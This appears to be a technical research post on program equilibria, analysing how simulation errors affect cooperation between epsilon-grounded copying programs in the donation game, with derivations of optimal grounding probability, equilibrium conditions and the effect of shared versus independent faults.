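The survey also gives the row's capacity, the most information it can reliably carry per use. At δ = 0.01, the capacity is 0.92 bits for one channel, 0.56 bits for ten in a row, and 0.013 bits for a hundred. In an information theory exercise from EPFL, students prove that the capacity tends to zero as the row gets longer if the intermediate stations do no processing. The copying programs do no processing either, because each passes on the one move it receives and has nothing to check it against.

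*On binary channels and their cascades* (Silverman, 1955) is the standard early treatment of unequal error rates. It compares channels with the same individual capacity and finds that symmetric ones generally keep the most capacity when connected in series, except when the capacity is small. In that case, the best channel always transmits one of its two symbols correctly, as a simulation without false cooperations does.

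The comparison is different if the channels have the same error rate per affected symbol instead of the same capacity. One-sided errors then leave less cooperation at the top of a long chain, but whether the top program cooperates depends more on what the bottom program did. In a chain of depth 100 with symmetric errors of 1%, the chance of cooperation at the top is 0.566 if the bottom program cooperates and 0.434 if it defects, a difference of 0.13. With only false defections, at the same rate, the chances are 0.366 and 0, a difference of 0.37.

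## How often a program should cooperate without simulating

A designer who can't make simulations more reliable can still shorten the chain of simulations by raising the grounding probability ε. Shorter chains contain fewer errors, but a higher ε also makes the program cooperate more often with opponents it hasn't checked.

### Error rate times depth

The self-play cooperation rate p is easier to work with as a chance of defection. Subtracting the formula for p from 1 leaves the numerator

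1 − (1 − ε)λ − ε − (1 − ε)β = (1 − ε)(1 − λ − β) = (1 − ε)α,

so

1 − p = (1 − ε)α / (ε + (1 − ε)(α + β)).

Now divide the top and bottom by ε, and write m for the mean depth (1 − ε)/ε:

1 − p = αm / (1 + (α + β)m).

The grounding probability ε appears only in the mean depth m, which is always multiplied by an error rate. For small ε, m is close to 1/ε, so p depends on the ratio of the error rates to ε. With error rates of 1%, that ratio is 0.1 at ε = 0.1 but 10 at ε = 0.001, which is why p was so much lower at the smaller ε.

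Holding the ratio fixed keeps p almost constant, even when both numbers change a hundredfold:

| ε | p if δ is a tenth of ε | p if δ equals ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.924 | 0.679 |
| 0.01 | 0.917 | 0.668 |
| 0.001 | 0.917 | 0.667 |

If a designer makes simulations ten times more reliable and then cuts ε to a tenth of its old value, the programs cooperate no more often than before.

### Why the order of limits matters

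The usual advice is to make ε small. The abstract of Oesterheld's 2018 paper describes a program that cooperates "with some small probability", and he repeats the point in the AXRP interview. Cooper and colleagues have a mathematical reason for keeping ε small: they use the correspondence with repeated games to prove which payoffs their programs can sustain, and the proof works once ε is small enough. A smaller ε also makes a simulation more likely to reveal that a player has deviated. The main drawback is a longer running time, which grows at most polynomially in 1/ε if the programs store and reuse the results of their simulations and the rules they apply to those results are quick to compute.

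With errors, the limit of p depends on how quickly ε shrinks relative to the error rates. If ε stays fixed while the error rates go to zero, αm goes to zero and p goes to 1. If the error rates stay fixed while ε goes to zero, m grows without bound and p goes to β/(α + β), the same limit as for a single very long chain. If δ and ε shrink together so that δ/ε stays equal to x, p approaches 1 − x/(1 + 2x), which can be anything between one half and 1. A tiny ε is therefore safe only if the error rates go to zero faster than ε, or if there are no false defections.

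The theory of repeated games contains the same ambiguity. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, give a formula for how often two players cooperate in an infinitely repeated donation game if each reacts only to the other's last move. The formula doesn't depend on the opening moves except in a few corner cases. One of these is tit for tat against itself, where the formula gives 0/0 and the paper sets the value to one half. That is the right limit for players who make rare, symmetric mistakes. But the limit is 1 if the players make no mistakes and cooperate regardless of the last move with a small probability that shrinks to zero. The noise-free theory of grounded copying programs uses this second limit.

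How long a cooperative start lasts depends on the error rate. According to *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016), players with error rate e leave their starting pattern after about 1/e rounds. Nearly all the cooperation in a chain of copying programs comes from the program at the bottom, so the chain has to be much shorter than 1/e.

A small ε can also create new errors. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that BudgetBot, which has a one-second limit, can run out of time against a grounded copying program. If a time limit cuts off every chain with 100 or more nested simulations, it cuts off 37% of chains at ε = 0.01 but only about one in 38,000 at ε = 0.1.

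### What a large ε costs

Against a program that always defects, the grounded copying program cooperates with probability

k = ε + (1 − ε)β.

The first term comes from grounding and the second from false cooperations. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01, k is 0.109, so the defector gets 0.327 on average and the owner of the copying program loses 0.109.

In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld describes a strategy's exploitability as how much more the other player can get than the player using it. He calls tit for tat very slightly exploitable, and the corresponding program has the same weakness. In the donation game the gap is (b + c)k, which is 0.44 in the example above but would be about 1.7 at ε = 0.41. "Very slightly" is therefore accurate only when ε is small.

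A large ε also weakens the threat that keeps the other player cooperative. If Ben's program becomes one percentage point more likely to cooperate, Ann's becomes r points more likely, where r = (1 − ε)λ is its responsiveness. With errors, r takes the place of 1 − ε in the incentive condition, which becomes br ≥ c, or

ε ≤ 1 − c/(bλ).

With symmetric errors of 1%, the limit is 0.66, slightly below the noise-free limit of 2/3.

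Other games can have much tighter limits. In the three-player game of Cooper and colleagues, where player 1 can punish only one of the others, a player who defects gains 5. If the others notice, the defector loses 3 from player 1's punishment and another 3 from the remaining player's defection. Each of them notices with probability at least 1 − ε, so defecting has no expected benefit if 6(1 − ε) ≥ 5, or ε ≤ 1/6.

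Some cautious opponents would also refuse to cooperate with a program that has a large ε. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld considers a version of PrudentBot, which searches for mathematical proofs about its opponent's behaviour. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector with at least some required probability. If the requirement is 90%, PrudentBot defects against every grounded copying program with ε above 0.1. The copying program still cooperates whenever it grounds, so PrudentBot exploits it just as an unconditional defector would.

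### The best ε when some opponents always defect

How to balance these costs depends on the opponents. Suppose a share θ of them always defect, and the rest submit the same grounded copying program as Ann, with the same ε. Her average payoff is

W = (1 − θ)(b − c)p − θck.

To find the best common value of ε, we need to know how fast p and k rise with it. The formula for defection in self-play can be written as 1 − p = α(1 − ε)/(1 − r), and the quotient rule gives

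dp/dε = [α(1 − r) + α(1 − ε)λ]/(1 − r)² = α/(1 − r)²,

because (1 − ε)λ is r. The rate for k is just 1 − β. At the maximum, the gain from a little more grounding equals its cost:

(1 − θ)(b − c)α/(1 − r)² = θc(1 − β).

Solving for 1 − r gives

1 − r = √[(1 − θ)(b − c)α / (θc(1 − β))].

Since 1 − r = α + β + λε, the best grounding probability is

ε = (1 − r − α − β)/λ.

The gain from more grounding shrinks as ε rises, while the cost stays constant, so there is only one maximum. (If the formula gives a value outside the range from 0 to 1, the best ε is at the nearer end of the range, or just above 0 at the lower end, so that the programs still halt.)

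With θ = 0.1, α = β = 0.01, b = 3 and c = 1, we get 1 − r = √(0.018/0.099) = 0.426, and ε = (0.426 − 0.02)/0.98 = 0.415. In self-play the program defects with probability 0.01 × 0.585/0.426, or about 1.4%. The mean depth is only 1.4 simulations.

It helps to compare this with other values of ε:

| ε | Cooperation in self-play | Cooperation with a defector | Ann's average payoff | Defector's payoff against Ann |
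|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.524 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.668 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.924 | 0.11 | 1.65 | 0.33 |
| 0.415 | 0.986 | 0.42 | 1.73 | 1.26 |
| 0.65 | 0.995 | 0.65 | 1.73 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.70 | 3 |

Any ε between 0.2 and 0.65 gives Ann a payoff within about 0.02 of her maximum, so she doesn't need to know θ or the error rates precisely. But ε = 0.01 lowers her payoff by more than half a point, so setting ε far too low is much worse than setting it somewhat too high.

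### The square-root rule

When errors are rare, there is a simpler way to see where the best ε comes from. Errors in self-play cost Ann about (1 − θ)(b − c)α/ε, and cooperating with defectors costs her about θcε. Doubling ε halves the first cost and doubles the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

ε ≈ √[(1 − θ)(b − c)α/(θc)].

So the best ε grows like the square root of the false defection rate. β has almost no effect on it. In the running example the rule is ε ≈ 4.2√α, and the exact formula gives:

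| α = β | Best ε | Defection in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.415 | 1.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.132 | 0.65% |
| 0.0001 | 0.042 | 0.23% |

Making errors a hundred times rarer justifies cutting ε by about a factor of ten. Under this rule, α/ε still goes to zero as α does, so in the limit the designer gets full cooperation and, if β also goes to zero, is no longer exploited by defectors.

Tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma offer some evidence for a similar conclusion. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* suggests that strategies should be more generous when there is noise and less generous when the game can end at random. The comparison is loose because a strategy in those tournaments can't choose how likely the game is to end, whereas ε determines both where the chain ends and how often the program cooperates unconditionally.

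### Checking the incentives

If the share of defectors is fixed at 10%, always cooperating (ε = 1) gives Ann 1.70, which is more than she gets with ε = 0.1. But Ann still has a reason to simulate, because if her program always cooperated, every opponent would do better by defecting against it.

The best ε therefore also has to satisfy the incentive condition. ε = 0.415 does, because the responsiveness is 1 − 0.426 = 0.574, which is above c/b = 1/3. Ben gets more against Ann by submitting the same program as her (1.97) than by always defecting (1.26).

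The condition limits the choice of ε when defectors are rare. It requires 1 − r ≤ 1 − c/b, and the right-hand side is 2/3 in the running example. With 1% errors of both kinds, the formula for the best ε gives a value too high to meet this condition if θ is below 1/23, or about 4.3%. A designer who expects fewer defectors than that should set ε to 0.66.

There is also a limit to how much cooperation any choice of ε can achieve without breaking the incentive condition. At the largest permitted ε, r = c/b and 1 − ε = c/(bλ), so the chance of defection in self-play is

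α(1 − ε)/(1 − r) = αc/(λ(b − c)).

This is about 0.5% with b = 3 and 5.1% with b = 1.2, although the error rates are the same. If cooperation is only slightly worthwhile, the threat of retaliation has to be strong, which requires longer chains.

A stricter test lets the share of defectors change. Without errors, the grounded copying program behaves like generous tit for tat, which always cooperates after cooperation and sometimes after defection. Tkadlec and colleagues study this strategy in populations where players tend to imitate whoever earns more. If the only other option is always defecting, and new strategies appear very rarely, the outcome in a large population depends on the chance of forgiving a defection. The population spends nearly all its time cooperating if that chance is below (b − c)/(b + c), and nearly all its time defecting if it is above. At the threshold, the two strategies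 earn the same in a population split equally between them.

In the running example the threshold is 1/2, or about 0.49 with 1% errors. An ε of 0.415 is low enough, but 0.6 is too high, even though it satisfies the incentive condition. This result depends on which strategies are available. When Tkadlec and colleagues add unconditional cooperators, a large population with rare mutations ends up defecting nearly all the time, because it can drift from reciprocity to unconditional cooperation, which defectors then exploit.

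### Two programs with different settings

Ann and Ben may choose different grounding probabilities, and one of them may have a better simulator. Let Ann's program have ε₁, α₁ and β₁, and Ben's ε₂, α₂ and β₂. Assume that the error rates belong to the program, so that Ann's program makes the same kinds of mistake when Ben's program simulates it as when it runs for real. Define k₁, r₁, k₂ and r₂ as before, using each program's own values. The chances of cooperation are then

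p₁ = k₁ + r₁p₂ and p₂ = k₂ + r₂p₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p₁ = k₁ + r₁k₂ + r₁r₂p₁, and so

p₁ = (k₁ + r₁k₂)/(1 − r₁r₂) and p₂ = (k₂ + r₂k₁)/(1 − r₁r₂).

This is the formula of Tkadlec and colleagues in different notation.

Suppose both programs cooperate without simulating with probability ε = 0.1. Ann's simulations are perfect, while Ben's misreport either move 1% of the time. Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that Ann's and Ben's programs defect. Ann's program defects only when it simulates and Ben's defects, so d₁ = 0.9d₂. Ben's program defects when its simulation misreports cooperation or correctly reports defection, so d₂ = 0.009 + 0.882d₁. Solving these gives d₁ = 0.039 and d₂ = 0.044. Ann's program defects almost as often as Ben's, despite its perfect simulations, because it copies the defections that his errors cause.

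Ann also loses more from Ben's errors than he does. She gets 1.908 and he gets 1.926, compared with 2 each if neither program made errors. In general, when only Ben's program makes errors, Ann loses

bd₂ − cd₁ = (b − cr₁)d₂,

and Ben loses

bd₁ − cd₂ = (br₁ − c)d₂.

Ben's loss is always smaller than Ann's, since r₁ is less than 1. His program's mistaken defections save him the cost of cooperating, and Ann's program doesn't copy all of them. He has a reason to fix his simulator as long as br₁ > c. But if Ann raises ε₁ to the limit set by the incentive condition, then br₁ = c and his errors don't lower his payoff.

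### Who should do the grounding?

A chain of simulations ends when either program cooperates without simulating, so a large ε in one program limits compounding errors for both. Suppose both programs have symmetric errors of 1%, and Ann's uses ε = 0.415 while Ben's uses ε = 0.01. Ann's program then cooperates with probability 0.974 and Ben's with probability 0.965, compared with 0.668 if both used ε = 0.01. Ben gets a payoff of 1.96 and Ann gets 1.92. Ben's program is also much harder to exploit, since it cooperates with an unconditional defector 2% of the time, compared with 42% for Ann's.

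Each player would therefore like the other to do most of the grounding. The value 0.415 is best if everyone has to use the same ε, but a player who could choose separately would pick a lower one. To find where this leads, write Ann's payoff against Ben as

bp₂ − cp₁ = bk₂ + (br₂ − c)p₁.

If both programs have the same error rates, differentiating the formula for p₁ shows that it rises with ε₁ at the rate α(1 + r₂)/(1 − r₁r₂)². When both also use the same ε, this becomes α/((1 − r)²(1 + r)). Neither player then gains by changing ε alone if

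(1 − θ)(br − c)α / ((1 − r)²(1 + r)) = θc(1 − β).

With the same numbers as before, r is about 0.746 and ε is about 0.24. Choosing separately lowers the average payoff only from 1.73 to 1.72. When errors are rare, r is close to 1, and the left-hand side is about half what it was for the common choice. The separately chosen ε is then smaller by a factor of √2, but it still follows the square-root rule.

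## Whether noisy copying programs remain in equilibrium

Suppose Ann is sure that Ben has submitted the noisy copying program. She can submit any program, not just a copying program with a different ε, so the pair is an equilibrium only if no other program would earn her more than copying does.

### The best reply to a noisy copying program

Whatever Ann submits, it cooperates against Ben's program with some probability x. Ben's program then cooperates with probability k + rx, where k is its chance of cooperating with an unconditional defector and r is its responsiveness. Ann's expected payoff is

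bk + (br − c)x.

If br is below c, Ann does best by always defecting. If br equals c, she does equally well with any x. If br is above c, she does best with x = 1.

Without errors, the copying program itself reached x = 1 against Ben's, so it was a best reply. With false defections it reaches only the self-play rate p, which is below 1. A program that always cooperates reaches 1 exactly, because it runs no simulations that could go wrong. So if br > c, Ann gains by switching to unconditional cooperation, and her gain is

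(1 − p)(br − c).

With ε = 0.1 and symmetric errors of 1%, r is 0.882 and p is 0.924, so the gain is 0.076 × 1.646, or about 0.13. Her payoff rises from 1.85 to 1.97. Two noisy copying programs are therefore not an exact equilibrium here, even though br is far above c. The condition br ≥ c ensures that she can't gain by defecting, but it doesn't ensure that copying is her best reply.

False cooperations alone don't cause this problem, because p is then 1 and there is nothing to gain. The equilibrium holds as long as br ≥ c.

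*Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) proves a similar result for infinitely repeated games. The strategies it considers react only to the opponent's last action, and the payoffs are additive, meaning that each is the sum of a part that depends on the player's own action and a part that depends on the opponent's. Against such a strategy, an opponent's payoff depends only on how often it plays each action. So a strategy that both cooperates and defects against itself can be an equilibrium only if always cooperating and always defecting earn the same against it. For a copying program with false defections, that means br = c.

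*The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2021) explains a related difficulty in repeated games where each player privately receives a noisy signal of the other's move. The threat to stop cooperating for good fails in such games, however precise the signals are, because a player who expects the opponent to cooperate will blame a bad signal on noise and won't punish, so the opponent is free to defect. Ben can't reconsider in this way, because his program retaliates automatically. But Ann can reason like this when she chooses her program. If she is sure that Ben has submitted the copying program, she knows that any "defect" report her own copying program receives will come from an error somewhere in the chain. Retaliating would then only make Ben's program cooperate less with her.

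### When the other player expects unconditional cooperation

At first Ann's switch also helps Ben. His copying program now cooperates 99.1% of the time and earns him 2.01 instead of 1.85. But if he expects her to cooperate unconditionally, he can earn 3 by always defecting, and Ann's best reply to that is to defect too. A chain of best replies that starts with two copying programs therefore ends in mutual defection.

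The players submit their programs only once, though, so this chain matters only if they anticipate it or learn from earlier games. Suppose Ben thinks that Ann has submitted either an unconditional cooperator or the copying program. Defecting earns him 0.99 more than copying does against the cooperator, but 1.52 less against the copying program. He should therefore defect only if he thinks the cooperator is more than about 61% likely.

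### Generosity

Another way to limit the damage from errors is to forgive some of the reported defections. Molander (1985) proposed this for tit for tat in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*. He showed that even arbitrarily low noise makes the strategy perform drastically worse, and that some unconditional generosity can fix this without a risk of exploitation.

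For the copying program, let the generosity g be the chance that it cooperates even though its simulation reported defection. Ben's program now defects only if it does not ground, receives "defect" and does not forgive. The probability of this is

(1 − ε)(1 − g)(1 − β − λx).

The grounding probability and the generosity appear only in the product s = (1 − ε)(1 − g), which is the chance that the report decides the program's move. In terms of s, the responsiveness is r = sλ and the chance of cooperating with a defector is k = 1 − s(1 − β). In self-play, x = p, so the chance of defection satisfies

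1 − p = s(1 − β − λp) = s[α + λ(1 − p)],

which gives

1 − p = sα/(1 − sλ).

A program with ε = 0.1 and g = 0.2 has s = 0.72, so it cooperates exactly as often against any opponent as a program with ε = 0.28 and no generosity.

This is because the program could decide whether to forgive before it runs the simulation. If it is going to forgive, it will cooperate whatever the simulation returns, so it can skip the simulation, which is just grounding. Filan made a similar point in the AXRP interview, suggesting that a small chance of forgiving could be included in the initial ε. Oesterheld replied that a program could also be more cooperative deterministically, by always answering with slightly more cooperation than it saw. That requires a game with several degrees of cooperation, and the donation game has only two moves.

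The two settings differ in running time, with a mean depth of 9 for ε = 0.1 and g = 0.2, compared with 2.6 for ε = 0.28. Generosity also can't fully replace grounding, because two programs with ε = 0 never halt at any level of generosity. A designer who is free to choose ε therefore has little reason to add generosity.

### Making every reply equally good

Ben can remove Ann's reason to switch by choosing s so that br = c:

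s = c/(bλ).

In the running example, s is 0.34. Ben can reach this value with ε = 0.66 alone, or with ε = 0.1 and g = 0.62. Ann then earns bk = 1.99 whatever she submits. Lesigang and colleagues call strategies with this property equalizers. If both players choose s this way, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is again an exact equilibrium.

Theorists of repeated games with private signals have used indifference for the same purpose. Ely and Välimäki (1999) prove that in the prisoner's dilemma, patient players whose private signals are accurate enough can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure alone. Their strategies randomise. Later authors call such equilibria belief-free because an indifferent player doesn't need to guess what the opponent has seen.

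At br = c, two copying programs still defect against each other with probability αc/(λ(b − c)), or 0.5% in the running example. Generosity can't lower this minimum because it affects the probability of defection only through s. When errors are rare, λ is close to 1, so halving the false defection rate α roughly halves the minimum.

With b = 3, c = 1 and no generosity, symmetric errors have these effects:

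| Error rate (δ) | Fidelity (λ) | ε at which br = c | Defection in self-play | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.5% | 1.99 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 2.8% | 1.94 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.58 | 6.3% | 1.88 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 16.7% | 1.67 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.17 | 37.5% | 1.25 |

As errors become more common, the program has to ground less often, because it needs to act on more of its reports to keep the threat strong enough. Eventually it runs out of room. Since s can't exceed 1, r can't exceed λ, and if

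λ < c/b,

no choice of ε or g deters defection. In the running example this happens once symmetric errors exceed one third. With b = 1.2 it happens at only 8.3%. The same limit applies to any program that bases its move on a single report, because the strongest possible response is to cooperate after every "cooperate" and defect after every "defect".

So cooperation can fail even when the reports are still quite informative. At any fidelity below c/b, copying programs end in mutual defection, just as they do at λ = 0. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Duclaux and colleagues, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when programs had more information about each other. Similarly, the best payoff in the table rises with λ.

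With more players, the threshold can be higher. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to everyone, including herself, and each defector keeps 2 instead. Defecting gains a player 1, but costs her 1 for each other player who defects in response. Each program either grounds or copies one of the other two, chosen at random. Suppose one player becomes less likely to cooperate by an amount q, and each of the others responds by an amount z. A responding program is equally likely to simulate the deviator or the other responder, so

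z = r(q + z)/2, which gives z = rq/(2 − r).

Defecting doesn't pay if 2z ≥ q, which holds when r ≥ 2/3. Without errors, this is the limit ε ≤ 1/3 that Cooper and colleagues found. With errors, such a program can work only if λ is above 2/3, so the rate of symmetric errors must stay below one in six.

### How fragile is indifference?

At br = c, Ann earns 1.99 whether she always cooperates or always defects, but Ben gets 2.00 if she cooperates and loses 0.66 if she defects. He has no selfish reason to pick the value of s that keeps her indifferent, because her program makes him indifferent too.

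Indifference also lets defectors invade. In a large population where nearly everyone submits the equalizer and a few always defect, both types earn 1.99 against an equalizer. Against a defector, an equalizer loses 0.66 on average, while another defector loses nothing. The defectors therefore do better overall, however few there are.

Simulations by Lesigang and colleagues show a similar weakness in a donation game with a third, moderately cooperative action. They tested 100 random equilibria of each type, each against 100,000 random mutant strategies. Mutants invaded equalizers more often than any other type. The most robust equilibria used only one action against themselves, but false defections keep a copying program from always cooperating with itself unless it ignores its reports altogether.

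Ben must also know the error rates exactly. Suppose he sets ε = 0.66 because he believes that symmetric errors occur 1% of the time, but the true rate is 2%. Then br is about 0.98, slightly less than c, and Ann's best reply is to always defect. Switching from copying to defection raises her payoff by only 0.02 but lowers Ben's by about 2.65.

*Blackwell equilibria in repeated games* applies a comparable test to players' patience by requiring a strategy to remain optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor, rather than for one known value. If the players receive independent private signals, the only equilibrium that passes in games like the prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round. The discount factor corresponds to 1 − ε in a program game, and designers choose ε. They have much less control over the error rates, so those are more likely to cause trouble.

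### An approximate equilibrium may be enough

A designer can avoid the knife edge by grounding less often. If ε is below 0.66, Ann loses by defecting, although she can gain by always cooperating. With 1% symmetric errors, switching away from the copying program changes her payoff as follows:

| ε | Gain from always cooperating | Loss from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.52 |
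| 0.24 | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| 0.415 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 0.66 | 0 | 0 |

In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than some small amount by switching. At ε = 0.415 that amount is 0.01, which Ann might well ignore if finding and testing another program takes any effort. The incentive not to defect is about 70 times as large. It is also robust to mistakes about the error rate, since she would gain by defecting only if symmetric errors rose above 21%.

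For a fixed ε, the gain from always cooperating shrinks roughly in proportion to the error rates. At ε = 0.1, it falls from 0.13 to 0.015 when errors are ten times rarer. In a one-off game, a program that leaves a small incentive to always cooperate seems safer than one that gives the opponent no reason to cooperate. In a population that learns, even a small advantage can matter, because it adds to the drift towards unconditional cooperation that Tkadlec and colleagues found.

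### A few real defectors

Ann is tempted to stop simulating because she is sure that Ben isn't a defector. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* describes the standard solution to the same problem in repeated games, which is to let players randomise between cooperation and defection in the first period. A bad signal may then reflect a real defection, so responding to it makes sense.

Unconditional defectors can have the same effect in a program game. Suppose 10% of opponents always defect, and the rest submit copying programs with ε = 0.24, the value players reach when each chooses ε separately and the error rate is 1%. Ann then earns 1.72 on average by submitting the same program, 1.68 by always cooperating and 0.67 by always defecting. Any other value of ε would also earn her less. She therefore has a positive reason to cooperate with other copying programs and to keep simulating.

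Even 1% of defectors is enough to give Ann a reason to keep simulating. The separately chosen ε is then about 0.52, and always defecting would lower her payoff by about 0.40. Always cooperating would lower it by only 0.001, so she has very little reason to simulate rather than always cooperate. As the share of defectors approaches zero, ε approaches 0.66 and her incentive not to defect also vanishes. The exact equilibrium with br = c is the limit of these cases.

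This solution requires some players to defect for reasons other than maximising their payoffs, such as a bug or an author who misunderstood the game. If the defectors were maximising their payoffs, they would switch to the copying program, and the incentives they provide would disappear.

### When payoffs are not additive

So far, each player's payoff has depended only on how often each program cooperates. Suppose instead that mutual cooperation adds an extra amount d to both players' payoffs, where d may be negative. Now it also matters how often the two programs cooperate together. Their actual moves are independent if their random tapes and errors are, so this happens with probability x(k + rx), and Ann's payoff is

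b(k + rx) − cx + dx(k + rx) = bk + (br − c + dk)x + drx².

If d is positive, this curve bends upwards, so its highest point is at x = 0 or x = 1. A copying program with false defections always has an x strictly between 0 and 1, so no amount of grounding or generosity can make it an exact best reply when d is positive, although it may still come close.

If d is negative, the curve bends downwards and can peak between 0 and 1. For example, if d = −0.5, mutual cooperation gives each player 1.5 instead of 2. With errors still at 1% and ε = 0.393, the peak is at x = 0.985, which is also how often the two copying programs cooperate. The pair is then an exact equilibrium in which each player earns 1.48, while a player who always defected would earn 1.20. In this game the designer can therefore have both an exact equilibrium and a real deterrent.

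Results from repeated games are less help here because the two players' moves in the same round of a repeated game can be correlated through their shared history, whereas the actual programs' moves are independent. Cooper and colleagues find a simple correspondence for their programs without shared random numbers when payoffs are additive, but none in general.

The sign of d also matters in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019), which models a large population of players who meet at random and see only a record of their partner's own past actions. Cooperation in a strict equilibrium is impossible in this model if payoffs are submodular, meaning that defecting gains a player more against a cooperator than against a defector. In the game above, this is the case of negative d, which allowed an exact equilibrium between copying programs. The results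 are compatible because a strict equilibrium requires each player to have only one best reply. Ann has many best replies, since any program that cooperates against Ben's 98.5% of the time earns her the same payoff.

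## Whether errors at different levels are independent

The results so far assume that errors at different levels of the chain are independent. If a single fault affects every level at once, the same error rate does much less damage.

### One fault instead of many

Suppose both programs ground with probability ε = 0.01 and the only errors are false defections, at rate α = 0.01. If errors at different levels are independent, the self-play cooperation rate p is about 0.50, as before.

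Now suppose that one draw at the start of a run decides whether the whole run is faulty, and that a faulty run turns every report of "cooperate" into "defect". Any particular report of cooperation still goes wrong 1% of the time. But the actual program defects only if its run is faulty and it doesn't ground at once, so

p = 1 − α(1 − ε) ≈ 0.99.

A chain has 99 reports on average, so the expected number of faulty reports is 0.99 whether faults are independent or shared. Independent faults are spread over about half of all chains, while shared faults all fall in one chain in a hundred. One false defection spoils a chain, and further ones in the same chain do no extra harm.

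A chain of copies does better if its failures coincide. Engineers usually want components to fail independently so that a backup survives when the main part breaks, but a chain of copies has no backup.

Real errors are probably a mixture. Let φ be the chance of a shared fault, and let α′ be the rate of independent false defections in the remaining runs. In a faulty run the program cooperates only by grounding, so

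p = φε + (1 − φ) × ε/(1 − (1 − ε)(1 − α′)).

In the next table, the total error rate, φ + (1 − φ)α′, is fixed at 1%. The last column gives the best common ε when 10% of opponents always defect, b = 3 and c = 1. At that ε, the gain from more grounding, 1.8 × dp/dε, equals the loss from it, 0.1.

| Share of the error rate that comes from shared faults | p at ε = 0.01 | Best ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
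| 50% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.99 | just above 0 |

If all faults are shared, raising ε increases p at a rate of only α, or 0.01. The gain is 0.018, well below the loss, so the usual advice to make ε tiny is right again. But a small fraction of independent faults is enough to change this. When 90% of the error rate is shared, the programs still defect ten times as often as when all of it is shared.

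### Incentives under a shared fault

If false defections occur independently at a rate of 1% and ε = 0.1, Ann could gain 0.14 by replacing her copying program with one that always cooperates. If the false defections come from a shared fault instead, she has no incentive to switch.

Suppose that Ann's and Ben's machines fail separately, each with probability α, and that Ben submits the copying program. Let Ann's program cooperate with probability x in a sound run and y in a faulty one. In a sound run, Ben's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. In a faulty run it receives "defect" whatever Ann's program did, so it cooperates with probability ε. Ann's expected payoff is therefore

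b[ε + (1 − α)(1 − ε)x] − c[(1 − α)x + αy].

She does best with y = 0, and with x = 1 as long as (1 − ε)b ≥ c, which is the condition from the theory without errors. Her copying program has x = 1 and y = ε, so it earns only αεc, or 0.001, less than the best possible payoff. A program that always cooperates has x = y = 1 and earns 0.009 less than the copying program.

When errors are independent, Ann's simulated program sometimes defects by mistake, and Ben's program then retaliates. The same mistake doesn't lower her payoff if it comes from a shared fault, because Ben's program would have received "defect" anyway.

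### Odd and even depths

A shared symmetric fault reverses every report in the chain. The program at the bottom grounds and cooperates, the one above it receives "defect" and copies it, and the next one receives "cooperate". The actual program therefore cooperates if the depth is even and defects if it is odd.

With a 1% chance of such a fault, the chances of cooperation are:

| Depth | Independent errors | Shared fault |
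|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.917 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.568 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.566 | 1 |

To average over the depth, let x be the chance of cooperation in a faulty run. The program either grounds or does the opposite of a program in the same position, so

x = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − x), which gives x = 1/(2 − ε).

Overall, the programs cooperate with probability 1 − δ(1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is about 1 − δ/2 for small ε. If ε and δ are both 0.01, this probability is 0.995, compared with 0.668 when errors are independent.

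A limit on the depth can upset this balance. In the example from Kovarik and colleagues, a simulating device goes at most three levels deep, and the depth is odd with probability 0.672. Copying programs with these depth probabilities would defect in about two thirds of faulty runs.

The pattern changes again if the fault is a bug in Ann's code that reverses every report her program receives. Ben's program reads its own simulations correctly, so only every second report is wrong. Ann's actual program then defects at depths 1 and 2, cooperates at depths 3 and 4, defects at 5 and 6, and so on.

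### Which errors should be shared

All the levels in Ann's run are on her machine, including the ones that run Ben's program, so a damaged interpreter or a memory bit stuck at 0 could affect them all. By contrast, a bug in her code also appears when Ben's machine simulates her program.

An error in the model of the opponent is probably shared across levels too. If Ann has last week's version of Ben's program, her chain uses that version at every level where Ben's program should run. If the old version always defects, the chain stops at level 1 and Ann's program defects whenever it simulates, however deep a normal chain would go. Memoisation also makes errors shared, because a program that reuses a stored result repeats any error in it.

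Other errors should be independent at each level, such as a random memory fault or a wrong answer that a language model occasionally samples even though it usually interprets the prompt correctly. If the prompt is ambiguous, however, the model may misread it in the same way at every level.

Programs at different levels can share even their random numbers. The programs of Cooper and colleagues pass the later part of their random tape to the next level. Each program reads along the tape until it finds a number below ε, and the number just after that is the same at every level. An error that depended on this number would occur at every level or at none.

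Cooper and colleagues show how a player could exploit this. Three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate, but one submits a program that defects whenever the shared number is below ¾. Its moves are the same at every level, so simulating more levels doesn't make the other programs more likely to detect a defection. They detect one with probability at most ¾, and the deviating pirate averages more than 10 pieces.

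### Models that read programs

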